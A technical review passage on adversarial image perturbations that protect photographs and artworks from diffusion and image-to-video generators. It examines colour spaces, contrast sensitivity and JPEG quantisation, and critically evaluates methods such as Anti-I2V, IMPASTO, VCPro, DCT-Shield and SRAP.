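where r, g and b are the light intensities of the three primaries, each roughly proportional to the stored pixel value raised to the power 2.2. Luma uses the stored values themselves, with weights from an older television system.

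If a pattern on mid-grey raises and lowers red by 8 levels, green must move the opposite way by 4.1 levels to keep luma constant, but by only 2.4 to keep luminance constant. The constant-luma pattern therefore has a luminance contrast of about 2.1%. At 13 cycles per degree, people no longer see the colour difference, but the pattern would still be visible because the brightness threshold in Ahumada's formula is about 1.4%. On a strong red with pixel values of 200, 60 and 60, the same change has a luminance contrast of about 4%.

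The CIELAB colour space avoids this particular error. It starts from light intensities and combines them into three sums X, Y and Z, of which Y is the luminance. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-I2V*, a method for protecting photographs from video generators, give the remaining steps as

L* = 116·f(Y/Yₙ) − 16

a* = 500·( f(X/Xₙ) − f(Y/Yₙ) )

b* = 200·( f(Y/Yₙ) − f(Z/Zₙ) )

The values with subscript n are those of white, and f is the cube root, except for very dark colours, where it is linear. L* depends only on luminance, so changing a* (green to red) and b* (blue to yellow) does not change luminance, as long as the screen can show the new colour.

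CIELAB is also designed so that equal distances correspond to equally visible colour differences. By the usual rule of thumb, people start to notice a difference of one or two units between large patches side by side. But its formulas don't account for spatial frequency, so a shift of 10 units counts the same whether it alternates every two pixels or tints the whole sky, although only the tint is easy to see. A limit on a* and b* alone is therefore not frequency-aware.

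### The brightness share of ordinary attacks

Attacks that work in RGB do not explicitly target brightness or colour, so the balance between the two in the changes they make gives some indication of what a model responds to. Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space*, attacked three classifiers using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the L2 distance between the original and altered images in each channel. Red, green and blue changed by nearly equal amounts. After conversion to YCbCr, the change in Y was larger than the change in Cb or Cr for every photograph, and on average about 1.4 to 1.7 times as large for the fast gradient sign method and PGD.

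Part of this difference comes from the conversion itself. If red, green and blue each changed by +ε or −ε independently, the standard deviation of the change in Y would be

ε·√(0.299² + 0.587² + 0.114²) ≈ 0.67ε

The same calculation gives 0.62ε for Cb and 0.66ε for Cr, so Y would be only 2% to 7% larger without any preference for brightness. The larger difference that Pestana and colleagues measured implies that the red, green and blue channels tend to change in the same direction. A ratio of 1.55 between Y and the colour channels, near the middle of their range, would correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 between the signs of the red, green and blue changes. All three would then change in the same direction at about half the pixels, compared with a quarter if they were independent.

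The size of the effect is uncertain because the measurements contain an anomaly. When Pestana and colleagues raised ε from 0.01 to 0.04 in their single-step attack on DenseNet-121, the distance in each RGB channel rose about fourfold, as expected, but the distance in Y rose by only 27%. The conversion from RGB to YCbCr is linear, so the YCbCr distances should also have risen about fourfold. Rounding or some other processing may have affected them.

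Pestana and colleagues think Y dominates because classifiers rely on shape and texture, which mostly appear as differences in brightness. They also built a defence that cleans only the Y channel and an attack that changes only Y. At ε = 0.002, the Y-only version of PGD fooled ResNet in 78.6% of cases, compared with 63.0% for ordinary PGD. At ε = 0.01, the figures were 100% and 90.6%.

This does not show that luma is a better place for a perturbation. A change of ε in Y alone moves red, green and blue by ε each, so ordinary PGD with the same limit can produce any luma-only perturbation and, if run well, should do at least as well. The PGD baseline was probably weak, because the accuracies that Pestana and colleagues report elsewhere for the same photographs imply that PGD succeeds at least 99% of the time at ε = 0.01. Their luma-only attack took many tiny steps, which may explain its lead.

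### Attacks that change only colour

If classifiers respond mostly to brightness, an attack that leaves brightness unchanged should be weaker. Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI*, tested this on 100 CIFAR-10 images with the fast gradient sign method. They converted the perturbation to a luma-chroma space, set the luma part to zero and converted the result back. The attack then generally failed to fool the classifier.

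Ho and Wookey's result may have a simple explanation: most of the attack's effect was in luma, which they set to zero. Wherever a signed step moves red, green and blue in the same direction, it changes only brightness, so removing the luma removes the whole change. Ho and Wookey suspected that the conversion scrambles the perturbation like a hash function, but it only multiplies by a fixed matrix and loses nothing except the part they set to zero.

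Ho and Wookey then tried an approximation that perturbed only pixels where at least one channel's gradient was positive and another's negative. This produced coloured speckle, which they called "rainbow snow" and found more visible than the ordinary attack. They finally did the opposite, perturbing only pixels where all three gradients had the same sign, which kept colours roughly constant. They combined this with a rule that restricted changes to detailed areas. Ho and Wookey, who were the only judges of how the images looked, found the result better than the ordinary attack on some images and worse on others.

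The speckle is consistent with the colour CSF because people look at the images enlarged. The images are 32 pixels wide and cover less than one degree on the monitor at their original size. Enlarged eightfold, an image has only 5 image pixels per degree, so its finest colour pattern is at 2.5 cycles per degree, well within the range of colour vision. At the original size, the same pattern would be at 20 cycles per degree, outside that range. The approximation also left out the different contributions of red, green and blue to brightness, so some of what Ho and Wookey saw may have been variation in luminance.

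Another approach lets the attack change any channel but measures the change as a colour difference. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack of this kind, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2020. It takes Carlini and Wagner's method, which minimises the L2 norm of δ together with a classification loss, and replaces the norm with CIEDE2000, a refinement of the distance in CIELAB. Among other corrections, CIEDE2000 gives less weight to differences between strongly saturated colours, so the attack can make large numerical changes where they alter the perceived colour little. But CIEDE2000 compares one pair of colours at a time, so it ignores spatial frequency, as CIELAB distance does.

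Aydin and colleagues change no colour values directly. Their attack leaves luma in place and moves the two chroma channels sideways by a small distance that varies from pixel to pixel. If the displacement at pixel (i, j) is (Δi, Δj), the new chroma value there is

c′(i, j) = c(i + Δi, j + Δj)

with interpolation between neighbouring pixels. The attack optimises the displacements by gradient descent and needs no norm limit. A "subpixel" version keeps each displacement component below one pixel.

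| Attack | CIFAR-10: success, LPIPS | 2017 competition images: success, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Chroma-shift, subpixel | 88.8%, 0.006 | 86.8%, 0.008 |
| Chroma-shift, unrestricted | 98.1%, 0.009 | 96.1%, 0.009 |
| Shift of all channels (stAdv) | 97.3%, 0.021 | 98.8%, 0.021 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100%, 0.006 | 100%, 0.013 |

These classifiers clearly respond to colour, but the colour-only attack has a lower success rate than Carlini and Wagner's. The attack doesn't work on grey photographs, and its reported success rate is somewhat flattering because Aydin and colleagues left out images with little colour, about 15% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of the competition images.

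The human study is more informative about premise 1. Participants saw an original image next to an identical copy, a chroma-shifted version or an stAdv version, and said whether the two were the same, with no time limit. They answered "same" for 87.0% of the identical pairs, 77.5% of the chroma-shifted pairs and 50.5% of the stAdv pairs. After correction for the 13% of identical pairs that participants called different, the detection rates are about 11% for the chroma-shifted images and 42% for the stAdv images.

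The study used only ten pictures, and Aydin and colleagues report 1,860 answers, although 77 participants with 30 pairs each should have given 2,310. Still, the gap between the two attacks is large, and both move pixels in the same way, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of leaving luma unchanged.

Chroma-shift probably avoids random coloured speckle because it reuses colours that are already next to the pixel. Shifting the chroma changes nothing in an area of uniform colour, so the attack can only act where colours vary. This is often at the edge of an object, where an unchanged brightness edge may also help to hide the perturbation. Converting the picture to greyscale removes the perturbation, but it also makes classifiers less accurate. Without colour, accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% on the competition images.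 Someone who used this defence before editing a colour photograph would lose its colours.

### Anti-I2V

Vu and colleagues apply colour perturbations to a generator. Anti-I2V protects a photograph of a person from image-to-video models, which use the photograph as the first frame and a text prompt to animate it. Each of its 200 iterations changes the picture in two stages:

1. It converts the photograph to CIELAB, adds perturbations to a* and b*, each limited to 16/255, and converts the result back to RGB.
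2. It takes the DCT of the three RGB channels, adds a perturbation to the coefficients and keeps the lowest 25% of frequencies. It then transforms back and clips every pixel value to within 16/255 of the original.

Gradient descent updates both perturbations together. The loss raises the video model's denoising error and includes terms that alter its internal features. One term pushes the features in the last three layers of the denoising network towards those of the third layer, which carry almost no information about the picture's content. Another pulls hidden features in both the encoder and the denoising network towards those of an unrelated image.

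The colour CSF supports only the first stage, and only in part. Vu and colleagues say that changes to a* and b* are less perceptible because they do not affect brightness, but this stage does not prevent broad patches of tint. On a mid-grey area, the RGB limit allows red and blue to rise by 16 levels while green falls by about 6. This keeps luminance constant and moves a* by about 13 units, which is an obvious change of colour over a large area.

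The second stage changes both brightness and colour at low frequencies, because Vu and colleagues expect these to influence the model most. If the lowest 25% means the lower half of the range in each direction, the band extends to 10 cycles per degree at 40 pixels per degree and includes the peak of brightness sensitivity. At that peak, a brightness wave with an amplitude of 16 levels on a uniform mid-grey would be more than 40 times its threshold. The printed algorithm also applies the frequency mask to the sum of photograph and perturbation, which would remove some of the photograph's fine detail, but this may be a mistake in the notation.

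An ablation separates the effects of the two stages. All versions used only the denoising loss and attacked the video model CogVideoX-5B, which produced 1,000 videos from 200 pictures. Identity match measures how similar the faces in the video are to those in the original photograph, using a face-recognition network. DINO similarity compares the frames with the photograph using features from a general vision network. Lower scores mean better protection in every column.

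| What the attack changes | Identity match | Video quality | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB values | 0.582 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| a* and b* | 0.672 | 0.765 | 0.833 |
| Low frequencies | 0.633 | 0.641 | 0.802 |
| RGB, a* and b* | 0.613 | 0.618 | 0.784 |
| RGB and low frequencies | 0.587 | 0.645 | 0.796 |
| a*, b* and low frequencies (Anti-I2V) | 0.582 | 0.610 | 0.781 |
| All three | 0.654 | 0.639 | 0.805 |

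Perturbing colour alone gave the least protection. For comparison, unprotected photographs in the main experiment, which used more pictures, scored 0.721, 0.802 and 0.828. Perturbing low frequencies alone degraded video quality more than the RGB attack did but hid the person's identity less. The two stages together hid identity as well as the RGB attack did, and were clearly more effective only at degrading video quality.

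These differences may not come from the choice of colour space. The final clip keeps every version within the same RGB limit, so the ordinary RGB attack could in principle find any perturbation that the others find. Adding RGB changes to Anti-I2V allowed a wider range of perturbations but made the protection worse on every measure. Vu and colleagues attribute this to splitting a fixed budget among more spaces, but the result also suggests that the outcome depends on how well the optimiser works on each version.

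Most of the improvement on identity came from the added losses, which lowered Anti-I2V's score from 0.582 to 0.462. With all of these losses, the RGB version scored 0.55 and Anti-I2V scored 0.46, so the two-stage design also helped with identity. Changing the limit on a* and b* from 16/255 to 8/255 or 32/255 changed the score by at most 0.011. The RGB limit stayed at 16/255 throughout, so these tests do not show the effect of a larger colour budget.

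In the main comparison, Anti-I2V lowered the identity match for faces to 0.448 on CogVideoX-5B, compared with 0.554 for the best of five older methods. The scores were 0.151 and 0.262 on DynamiCrafter, and 0.461 and 0.493 on Open-Sora. In a separate test on CogVideoX-5B, JPEG compression raised Anti-I2V's score only from 0.46 to 0.47, probably largely because the perturbation uses low frequencies, which JPEG preserves best.

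The evidence that Anti-I2V's changes are hard to see is weak. Among the six methods, it had the lowest SSIM (0.80), the second-lowest PSNR (32.2 dB) and the third-best LPIPS (0.200). Vu and colleagues argue that SSIM and PSNR penalise colour changes that people hardly notice. That is a fair objection to PSNR, but it doesn't apply to the brightness changes from the second stage. They also report no ratings by viewers. If the signs in their printed loss are correct, the attack even rewards a larger LPIPS distance from the original.

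### DCT-Shield with luma changes only

DCT-Shield, which changes the rounded DCT coefficients inside the JPEG pipeline, has a variant that instead perturbs Y and leaves Cb and Cr unchanged. Bala and colleagues say this keeps the perturbation highly imperceptible and makes it more robust to strong JPEG compression.

People see little fine detail in colour, so a protector may rely on premise 1 and hide δ there, as in the first stage of Anti-I2V. JPEG discards colour detail for the same reason, so a protector who expects compression may prefer to put δ in brightness, which protects premise 3.

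The *Supplementary for DCT-Shield* (2025) compares the luma-only variant with the full version in a graph, using LPIPS to measure both the visibility of the perturbation and the damage to the edit. The full version gave the better trade-off before compression, but the luma-only variant was better after compression at every JPEG level tested. The full version's advantage before compression suggests that Stable Diffusion's encoder responds to colour, although the full version also has 50% more coefficients (393,216 compared with 262,144 for a 512×512 image).

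It is less clear why leaving out colour should make the perturbation less visible, since people see brightness patterns better than colour patterns at all but the lowest frequencies. The reason may be the size of JPEG's rounding steps. DCT-Shield can change each coefficient by one step, and steps for chroma are often much larger than those for luma. For a horizontal pattern that repeats every 8 pixels, or 5 cycles per degree on the monitor, the example tables in the JPEG standard with the usual scaling for quality 95 give a step of 1 for luma and 10 for chroma. These steps produce waves with amplitudes of about 0.2 and 1.8 levels. The luma-only variant would then look cleaner because it makes smaller changes.

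The same tables help explain what happens after compression. At quality 50, the step for this pattern is 10 in luma and 99 in chroma, so in a flat area a luma wave needs an amplitude of about 0.9 levels to survive the rounding, and a chroma wave needs almost 9. Chroma's reduced resolution should matter less here, because DCT-Shield already makes its chroma changes at half resolution, and a second reduction on the same grid removes nothing more.

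### Fine colour at 40 pixels per degree

Reducing the resolution of the colour channels can itself remove much of a perturbation computed at full resolution, such as Anti-I2V's changes to a* and b*. JPEG commonly replaces each 2×2 block of chroma values with its mean, which leaves random colour noise with only a quarter of its energy. For a regular pattern, the loss depends on frequency, because averaging in pairs multiplies the amplitude of a wave by cos(πf), where f is its frequency in cycles per pixel. The half-size array cannot represent anything finer than one cycle every 4 original pixels. At 40 pixels per degree, that is 10 cycles per degree, slightly below the limit of colour vision at 11 or 12.

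| Vertical colour stripes repeat every | Cycles per degree | Within the range of colour vision? | What remains after halving the chroma resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 20 | no | nothing |
| 3 pixels | 13.3 | no | half the amplitude, at 6.7 cycles per degree |
| 4 pixels | 10 | barely | 0 to 71% of the amplitude, depending on alignment |
| 8 pixels | 5 | yes | 92% |
| 16 pixels | 2.5 | yes | 98% |
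| 80 pixels | 0.5 | yes, about as well as brightness | almost everything |

At this viewing distance, the colour patterns that people cannot see are almost exactly the ones that JPEG cannot store, so premises 1 and 3 conflict. A colour perturbation that survives the reduction is in the range of frequencies people can see, so it is invisible only if it stays below the threshold for its frequency.

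The row for 3 pixels shows that compression can also make a hidden colour perturbation visible. Suppose the chroma changes along a line of pixels are 12, −6, −6, repeated. The means of successive pairs are 3, 3, −6, and each covers two pixels, so the pattern now repeats every 6 pixels. Its amplitude has halved, but its frequency has moved from one that colour vision cannot detect to one that it can.

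The conflict is smaller on a sharper screen. On the phone with 95 pixels per degree, people cannot see colour patterns that repeat more often than about every 8 pixels, but the half-size chroma array can still carry those that repeat every 4 to 8 pixels. Later rounding may remove them if they are weak. On the monitor with fourfold zoom, the finest colour pattern that JPEG can store is at 2.5 cycles per degree, and people can see that and all coarser ones if the contrast is high enough.

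Even on the phone, these patterns are finer than one cell of Stable Diffusion's latent, so they can affect an edit only if the encoder converts them into coarser signals. Neither Anti-I2V nor DCT-Shield tests whether the encoder does this for colour.

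## Frequency-aware attacks on image generators

A limit on frequency or colour helps a protector only as part of a complete method that works against a real generator. IMPASTO, VCPro and DCT-Shield are complete methods against Stable Diffusion, and each applies knowledge of human vision differently. IMPASTO sets how strong δ may be in each part of the picture, VCPro penalises coarse changes, and DCT-Shield limits every JPEG coefficient separately. All three use encoder or diffusion attacks of the kind described earlier, so they differ mainly in how they shape δ.

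### IMPASTO's visibility maps

Ahn, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models*, present IMPASTO as an add-on for existing protectors. The editor they have in mind imitates an artist's style with DreamBooth, a method that fine-tunes a generator on a handful of pictures. IMPASTO works as follows:

1. It computes five maps of the original picture, each of which estimates how visible a change would be at every pixel. They use luminance adaptation, contrast masking, a CSF, the local standard deviation and the local entropy (how varied the nearby pixel values are).
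2. It combines the five into one map M, at first with equal weights.
3. It runs PGD on the existing protector's loss plus several penalties for visible changes.
4. It scales δ at each pixel, making it weaker where the map predicts that people will notice it.
5. Every four steps, it adjusts the weights of the five maps to suit the picture and estimates which areas need a stronger δ.

For an encoder attack towards a target image y, the main part of the objective is to minimise

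‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖² + max |Mᵢδᵢ|

where Mᵢ is close to 1 at pixels where changes are most visible. (This follows Ahn and colleagues' verbal description. Their printed formulas give the penalty the wrong sign and multiply δ by M itself, which would make it strongest where it is easiest to see.) The penalty acts only on pixels where Mᵢ|δᵢ| is currently largest, so the scaling in step 4 probably does most of the shaping.

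That scaling is mild. Continuous maps weakened δ by about half on average, so Ahn and colleagues instead sort the pixels into four groups by visibility and multiply δ by 1, 0.85, 0.72 or 0.61. With a budget of 16 levels, δ can still reach almost 10 levels in the quarter of the picture where changes are most visible, whereas the pixel-based JND described earlier allows about 4 levels in a clear sky.

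The CSF map uses the formula

H(f) = 2.6·(0.0192 + 0.114f)·exp(−(0.114f)^1.1), if f ≥ 7.9 cycles per degree

and a constant 0.98 at lower frequencies. There is also a correction for diagonal patterns. IMPASTO applies H to the picture and not to δ: it splits the picture's lightness into frequencies, multiplies them by H, transforms back and derives a weight for each pixel. At a given pixel, δ then has the same room whether its pattern is fine or coarse. Under the definitions used here, the CSF map therefore doesn't make IMPASTO frequency-aware. It is also unclear why the map allows strong changes mainly at edges, as Ahn and colleagues report, since filtering with H only produces a slightly blurred copy of the picture's lightness.

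Ahn and colleagues tested the maps on 150 paintings by 15 artists, using PhotoGuard, the encoder attack by Salman and colleagues. The protection FID below compares DreamBooth's imitations with the original paintings, so a higher value means better protection.

| Map | DISTS, protected vs original | Protection FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.212 | 299.1 |
| Luminance adaptation | 0.175 | 284.7 |
| Contrast masking | 0.169 | 280.8 |
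| CSF | 0.172 | 273.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.171 | 277.7 |
| Entropy | 0.174 | 277.3 |
| Average of the five | 0.170 | 277.9 |
| Weights learned per image | 0.171 | 286.8 |
| Random map | 0.170 | 278.1 |

Every map made the protected picture more similar to the original but weakened the protection. The CSF map had the lowest protection score. Ahn and colleagues think this is because it allows strong changes only in small areas, which leaves most of the painting poorly protected.

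The random map is not based on human vision, but it gives the same DISTS as the average of the five maps and almost the same FID. Ahn and colleagues explain that all the maps reduce the strength of δ by similar amounts. Most of the improvement in DISTS therefore comes from weakening the perturbation, regardless of where it is weakened.

PhotoGuard without a map but with a smaller budget had a DISTS of 0.181 and an FID of 277.6. A straight line through PhotoGuard's two results without a map gives an FID of about 271 at the CSF map's DISTS, while the map achieved 273.2. By these measures, the CSF map is barely better than weakening the attack everywhere.

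The visibility maps do seem to improve protection when IMPASTO learns their weights. It chooses weights that reduce the size of M∘δ while keeping the protection loss close to its value under equal weights. This gives a higher FID than the random map at about the same DISTS, 286.8 compared with 278.1. FID is unreliable with so few pictures, and the complete method scores 281.0 in one of the paper's tables and 279.3 in another. But the visibility maps also did better than random ones with all the other components in place, scoring 279.3 compared with 268.1. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the areas where people overlook changes may also be important for learning a style.

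To find the areas that need a stronger δ, IMPASTO adds a little noise to the latents of the original and protected pictures, lets the generator remove it, and decodes both. It then strengthens δ where the decoded pictures differ most by LPIPS. Ahn and colleagues take a large difference to mean both that the picture is easy to protect and that it needs more protection. In practice, their formula strengthens δ where it already has an effect. This step raised the FID from 279.2 to 281.0 and lowered DISTS from 0.159 to 0.157, but these changes may be random variation.

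IMPASTO limits δ by frequency only through one of its extra penalties, which uses the same wavelet filter φ as SSAH to penalise coarse changes, weighted by M. When Ahn and colleagues added this penalty to a version that already had the maps and an LPIPS penalty, DISTS stayed at 0.163 and the FID fell from 280.4 to 277.5. The frequency-aware penalty therefore did not measurably improve how the pictures looked, and it may have slightly weakened the protection.

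### VCPro's penalty on coarse changes

VCPro protects a chosen part of a photograph, such as a face. Mi, Tang and colleagues presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026, in *Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations*. The owner marks the important region with a mask m, which is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. If e is the denoising network's error at each position of the latent, the protection loss is

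R = ‖m∘e‖² − ‖(1 − m)∘e‖²

Raising R makes denoising fail inside the region and keeps it accurate outside. The mask applies only to the loss, so δ can still change any pixel.

Most protectors make δ as effective as the budget allows. Mi and colleagues argue that an imitation only needs to look clearly fake, so they search for the least visible δ that is good enough:

minimise D = ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖², subject to R ≥ α and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

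Here φ again keeps only the coarse wavelet band. To solve the problem, they minimise

c·D − R + α

with c = 0.1 and α = 0.5. In this form, α is a constant that has no effect on the gradient. As printed, the attack therefore doesn't aim for R = α but continues until the penalty and the protection loss balance. VCPro is in effect a diffusion attack with a penalty on coarse changes, and c determines how small those changes become.

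Mi and colleagues justify the penalty by saying that people are more sensitive to low frequencies, but this is true only above the peak of the CSF. D is the same for a given δ on smooth skin as on hair, as is SSAH's penalty, so the method is frequency-aware but not frequency-adaptive.

The ablation starts from Anti-DreamBooth, an earlier diffusion attack for photographs of people. The tests cover protection against DreamBooth and against Textual Inversion, which learns a new word for the subject without changing the generator. The last two columns give quality scores for the generated faces, so lower scores mean better protection.

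| Version | FID, protected vs original | PSNR | Faces, Textual Inversion | Faces, DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 96.2 | 32.4 dB | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| With the regional loss | 68.2 | 32.9 dB | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| With the smallest-δ objective | 30.1 | 35.0 dB | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| With both (VCPro) | 27.0 | 35.3 dB | 0.03 | 0.21 |

This ablation does not isolate the frequency term. The fourth row adds the smallest-δ objective and the wavelet distance together, and no version minimises the ordinary L2 norm instead. The rise in PSNR from 32.4 to 35.0 dB also means δ lost about 45% of its energy, so the lower FID comes at least partly from a weaker perturbation.

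Another test separates the two effects somewhat better. With a limit of 16/255, VCPro had a PSNR of 32.6 dB and an FID of 48.7. With a limit of 8/255, the version with only the regional loss had a similar PSNR, 32.9 dB, but an FID of 68.2. Average face quality was also similar, at 0.09 for VCPro and 0.11 for the other version. VCPro, which includes the coarse penalty, therefore had an FID almost 30% lower at nearly the same energy and protection. This supports the penalty indirectly, and only as measured by FID.

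Mi and colleagues also found that the smallest-δ objective without the regional loss produced streaky textures across the generated pictures. They take this as evidence that the frequencies in δ determine which frequencies are degraded in the output. If they are right, some fine changes pass through the encoder and affect the result, as premise 2 requires. But they do not report how much coarse energy remained in δ, so that energy could also have caused the streaks.

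### Protecting part of a picture

An attack on a classifier can hide δ by changing only a few pixels or a small region, because the classifier makes one decision about the whole image and a few strong changes can be enough to change that decision. Ahn and colleagues tried to protect a painting's style by perturbing only its central area or a face. The protection FID was 260.2, compared with 299.1 when δ covered the whole picture.

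Their explanation is that DreamBooth can still learn the style from the untouched textures. This fits how the training loss works, since it adds up the denoising error at every position of the latent, and each position depends mostly on nearby pixels. If δ covers a quarter of the painting, most of the remaining latent is nearly unchanged and still contains the artist's brushwork and colours.

The test provides less evidence about scattered pixels. Ahn and colleagues did not test changing one pixel in every 8×8 block, which would affect only 1/64 of the picture but reach every latent cell. They also give no FID for unprotected paintings in this comparison, so it is unclear how much protection the partial version provided.

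VCPro provides a similar comparison for faces. When Mi and colleagues restricted δ itself to the masked region, the face score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 under DreamBooth, not far below the 0.38 for unprotected photographs, and from 0.03 to 0.07 under Textual Inversion. Changes outside the face evidently helped to protect it. The restriction also lowered the FID from 27.0 to 18.6 in their table, although Mi and colleagues write that it gives a high FID and makes δ more obvious.

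Results from Gao and colleagues suggest that partial protection can work if it covers enough of the training material. They trained imitators on ten pictures per artist and varied how many of them WaveGuard had protected. Similarity to the artist's style was 0.663 with all ten protected and 0.664 with five. With only two protected it rose to 0.816, close to the 0.844 for ten clean pictures. On another measure of style, five protected pictures gave weaker protection than ten. Clean areas within a picture may also have a different effect from whole clean pictures.

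Partial protection works much better when the target model summarises a picture in a single description, as a face recogniser does. *SRAP* (Cho, Ko and Kang, 2026) defends photographs against face swapping, in which a model transfers one person's identity to a picture of someone else. It estimates how strongly each location affects a recognition network's output and perturbs only the most influential 30%, by up to 12/255. On one set of photographs, this lowered the identity match between the original person and the swapped face from 0.58 to 0.08.

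The only face-swapping model they tested, SimSwap, builds the new face from the recogniser's description of the source photograph. If that description is wrong, clean skin elsewhere in the photograph doesn't help. In this respect, attacking SimSwap is more like fooling a classifier than spoiling an artist's style, so their result does not conflict with that of Ahn and colleagues.

### DCT-Shield's limits on JPEG steps

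DCT-Shield sets its limits in the frequency domain. Bala and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Run the picture through the lossy steps of JPEG at quality 95, which gives a whole number for every coefficient.
2. Add a value between −1 and 1 to each of these numbers. These values are the perturbation.
3. Decode the result into pixels and compute its latent.
4. Use PGD to find the perturbation that makes the latent as small as possible, with 1,000 iterations and a step size of 0.1.

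The attack adds the perturbation after rounding because rounding has no useful gradient. It minimises ‖E(x′)‖, which requires no target image, and Bala and colleagues found that this worked better than aiming for one. They also tried attacking the whole diffusion process, which took more computation without much improvement. After the attack, the owner can save the picture in any format.

The method has half as many values to optimise as an attack on pixels. An H×W colour picture has 3HW pixel values. In JPEG, luma keeps its full resolution and has HW coefficients, but each chroma channel has only (H/2)(W/2) = HW/4. The total is

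HW + HW/4 + HW/4 = 3HW/2

The limit of 1 is the same for every coefficient, but its effect on the picture depends on frequency because each coefficient has its own rounding step. In most JPEG software, the step s for a table entry Q at a quality setting q of 50 or more is

s = (200 − 2q)·Q/100, rounded to a whole number of at least 1

At quality 95, this is about a tenth of the table entry. A change of one step in coefficient (u, v) adds a pattern with an amplitude of s·C(u)·C(v)/4 levels. The standard luma table gives these values:

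| Coefficient (u, v) | Table entry | Step at quality 95 | Amplitude, levels | Amplitude ÷ visibility threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 16 | 2 | 0.25 | – |
| (1, 0) | 11 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| (4, 0) | 24 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| (7, 0) | 61 | 6 | 1.06 | 0.8 |
| (7, 7) | 99 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

The last column uses Ahumada's formula for a mid-grey area on the desktop monitor described earlier. The amplitude at (7, 7) is 14 times that at (1, 0), but the two are about equally far below their thresholds. Across all patterns in the block, a full step is about 0.4 to 2 times the threshold, whereas a uniform limit of 8 levels allows a pattern at (1, 0) to reach 23 times its threshold. The JPEG table therefore makes a uniform limit on steps roughly follow human vision.

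Some patterns could still be visible on their own in a smooth area, and many faint ones could become visible together. DCT-Shield uses the same steps for every picture, so, like VCPro, it is frequency-aware but not frequency-adaptive.

These figures assume the standard tables and the usual scaling. Bala and colleagues give the quality as 0.95 and say the scaling factor is inversely related to it, but they give neither the table nor the exact formula. If their software does not round the steps to whole numbers, the steps for the coarsest and finest luma patterns are 1.6 and 9.9 instead of 2 and 10, which makes little difference.

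The reported PSNR is consistent with this assumption. If every luma and chroma coefficient changed by a full step, the PSNR would be about 25.0 dB, and almost four fifths of the perturbation's energy would come from chroma. The protected pictures averaged 27.6 dB, so δ had roughly half of the maximum allowed energy.

The limits also provide indirect evidence on premise 2. In luma, the 16 coarsest patterns (u and v both from 0 to 3) get 1.6% of the permitted energy, and the 16 finest (both from 4 to 7) get 56%. Equal limits at all frequencies would give each group 25%.

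To defend against inpainting, in which the editor replaces part of a picture, Bala and colleagues perturb only luma at quality 90, and they report that this disrupts the edits. At this setting, the coarsest group can change pixels by a root-mean-square average of at most 1.7 levels. Unless such small coarse changes are enough to disrupt the edits on their own, Stable Diffusion's encoder must respond to patterns finer than about 0.19 cycles per pixel. The default version is weaker evidence for this because it also allows larger coarse changes in colour.

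However, the main experiments don't show how much the frequency weighting contributes. Bala and colleagues compare DCT-Shield with other protectors, which also differ in their losses. To isolate the weighting, they would need a version with the same loss but equal steps at all frequencies, with the step size chosen so that it damages the edits as much as DCT-Shield does.

Working with DCT coefficients does not by itself match δ to human vision. Li, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation*, also run PGD on block DCT coefficients, but choose the permitted coefficients at random and give them all the same limit. They use the other coefficients for a hidden message that reveals whether someone has processed the picture. At first, taking signs and clipping in pixel space altered the coefficients reserved for the message, as described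 earlier, so they moved both operations to the DCT domain.

### Whether to keep the fine detail of a perturbation

VCPro and DCT-Shield direct δ towards fine patterns because people supposedly miss them. But Cho and colleagues found that the fine part of an ordinary PGD perturbation was easy to see in portraits, so their method, SRAP, removes much of it after every step.

They do this with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes each colour channel of δ as a sum of patterns, each the product of one column profile and one row profile. SRAP keeps the 50 strongest of the 512 patterns. In a test on ten pictures, these 50 contained 83% of the energy. High frequencies made up 93% of the energy in the discarded patterns. Cho and colleagues count a DCT coefficient as high-frequency if its entry in the standard luma table is at least 40.

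The SVD is only a rough frequency filter, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. A single-pixel checkerboard has the highest frequency an image can contain, but SRAP could keep it unchanged because it is the product of one alternating column and one alternating row, and so counts as a single pattern. Cho and colleagues measured the 50 patterns that SRAP keeps and found that 31% of their energy was still at high frequencies, compared with 42% for the complete perturbation.

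Cho and colleagues measure picture quality with LPIPS, PSNR and SSIM and report no ratings by viewers, so their tests do not establish whether fine noise is more visible than coarse noise. Also, much of the improvement may come from perturbing only 30% of the locations. If δ were equally strong everywhere, this alone would raise the PSNR by 5.2 dB, while removing 17% of δ's energy would add only 0.8 dB.

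The two views conflict less than they seem to. A perturbation limited to 12/255 can be far above the visibility threshold at both fine and coarse frequencies, especially on smooth skin, so removing any part of it makes the picture look better. VCPro assumes that a fine pattern is harder to see than a coarse one that gives the same protection. Neither group tests this directly. A direct test would require perturbations from different frequency bands that protect equally well, and people to judge how visible they are.

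WaveGuard separates frequencies only inside its network, and the finished δ has a uniform limit of 8/255. When Gao and colleagues removed the whole wavelet module, style similarity rose from 0.640 to 0.706, so protection became weaker. LPIPS stayed at 0.089 and PSNR changed by only 0.2 dB. The frequency processing made δ more effective without making it noticeably less visible.

Trained protectors are attractive because they are fast. WaveGuard needs about 0.025 seconds per picture, compared with 20 seconds for Mist. IMPASTO, timed on different hardware, takes about 30 seconds when added to PhotoGuard. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) also avoids optimising each picture separately, by training a diffusion model to generate the perturbations.

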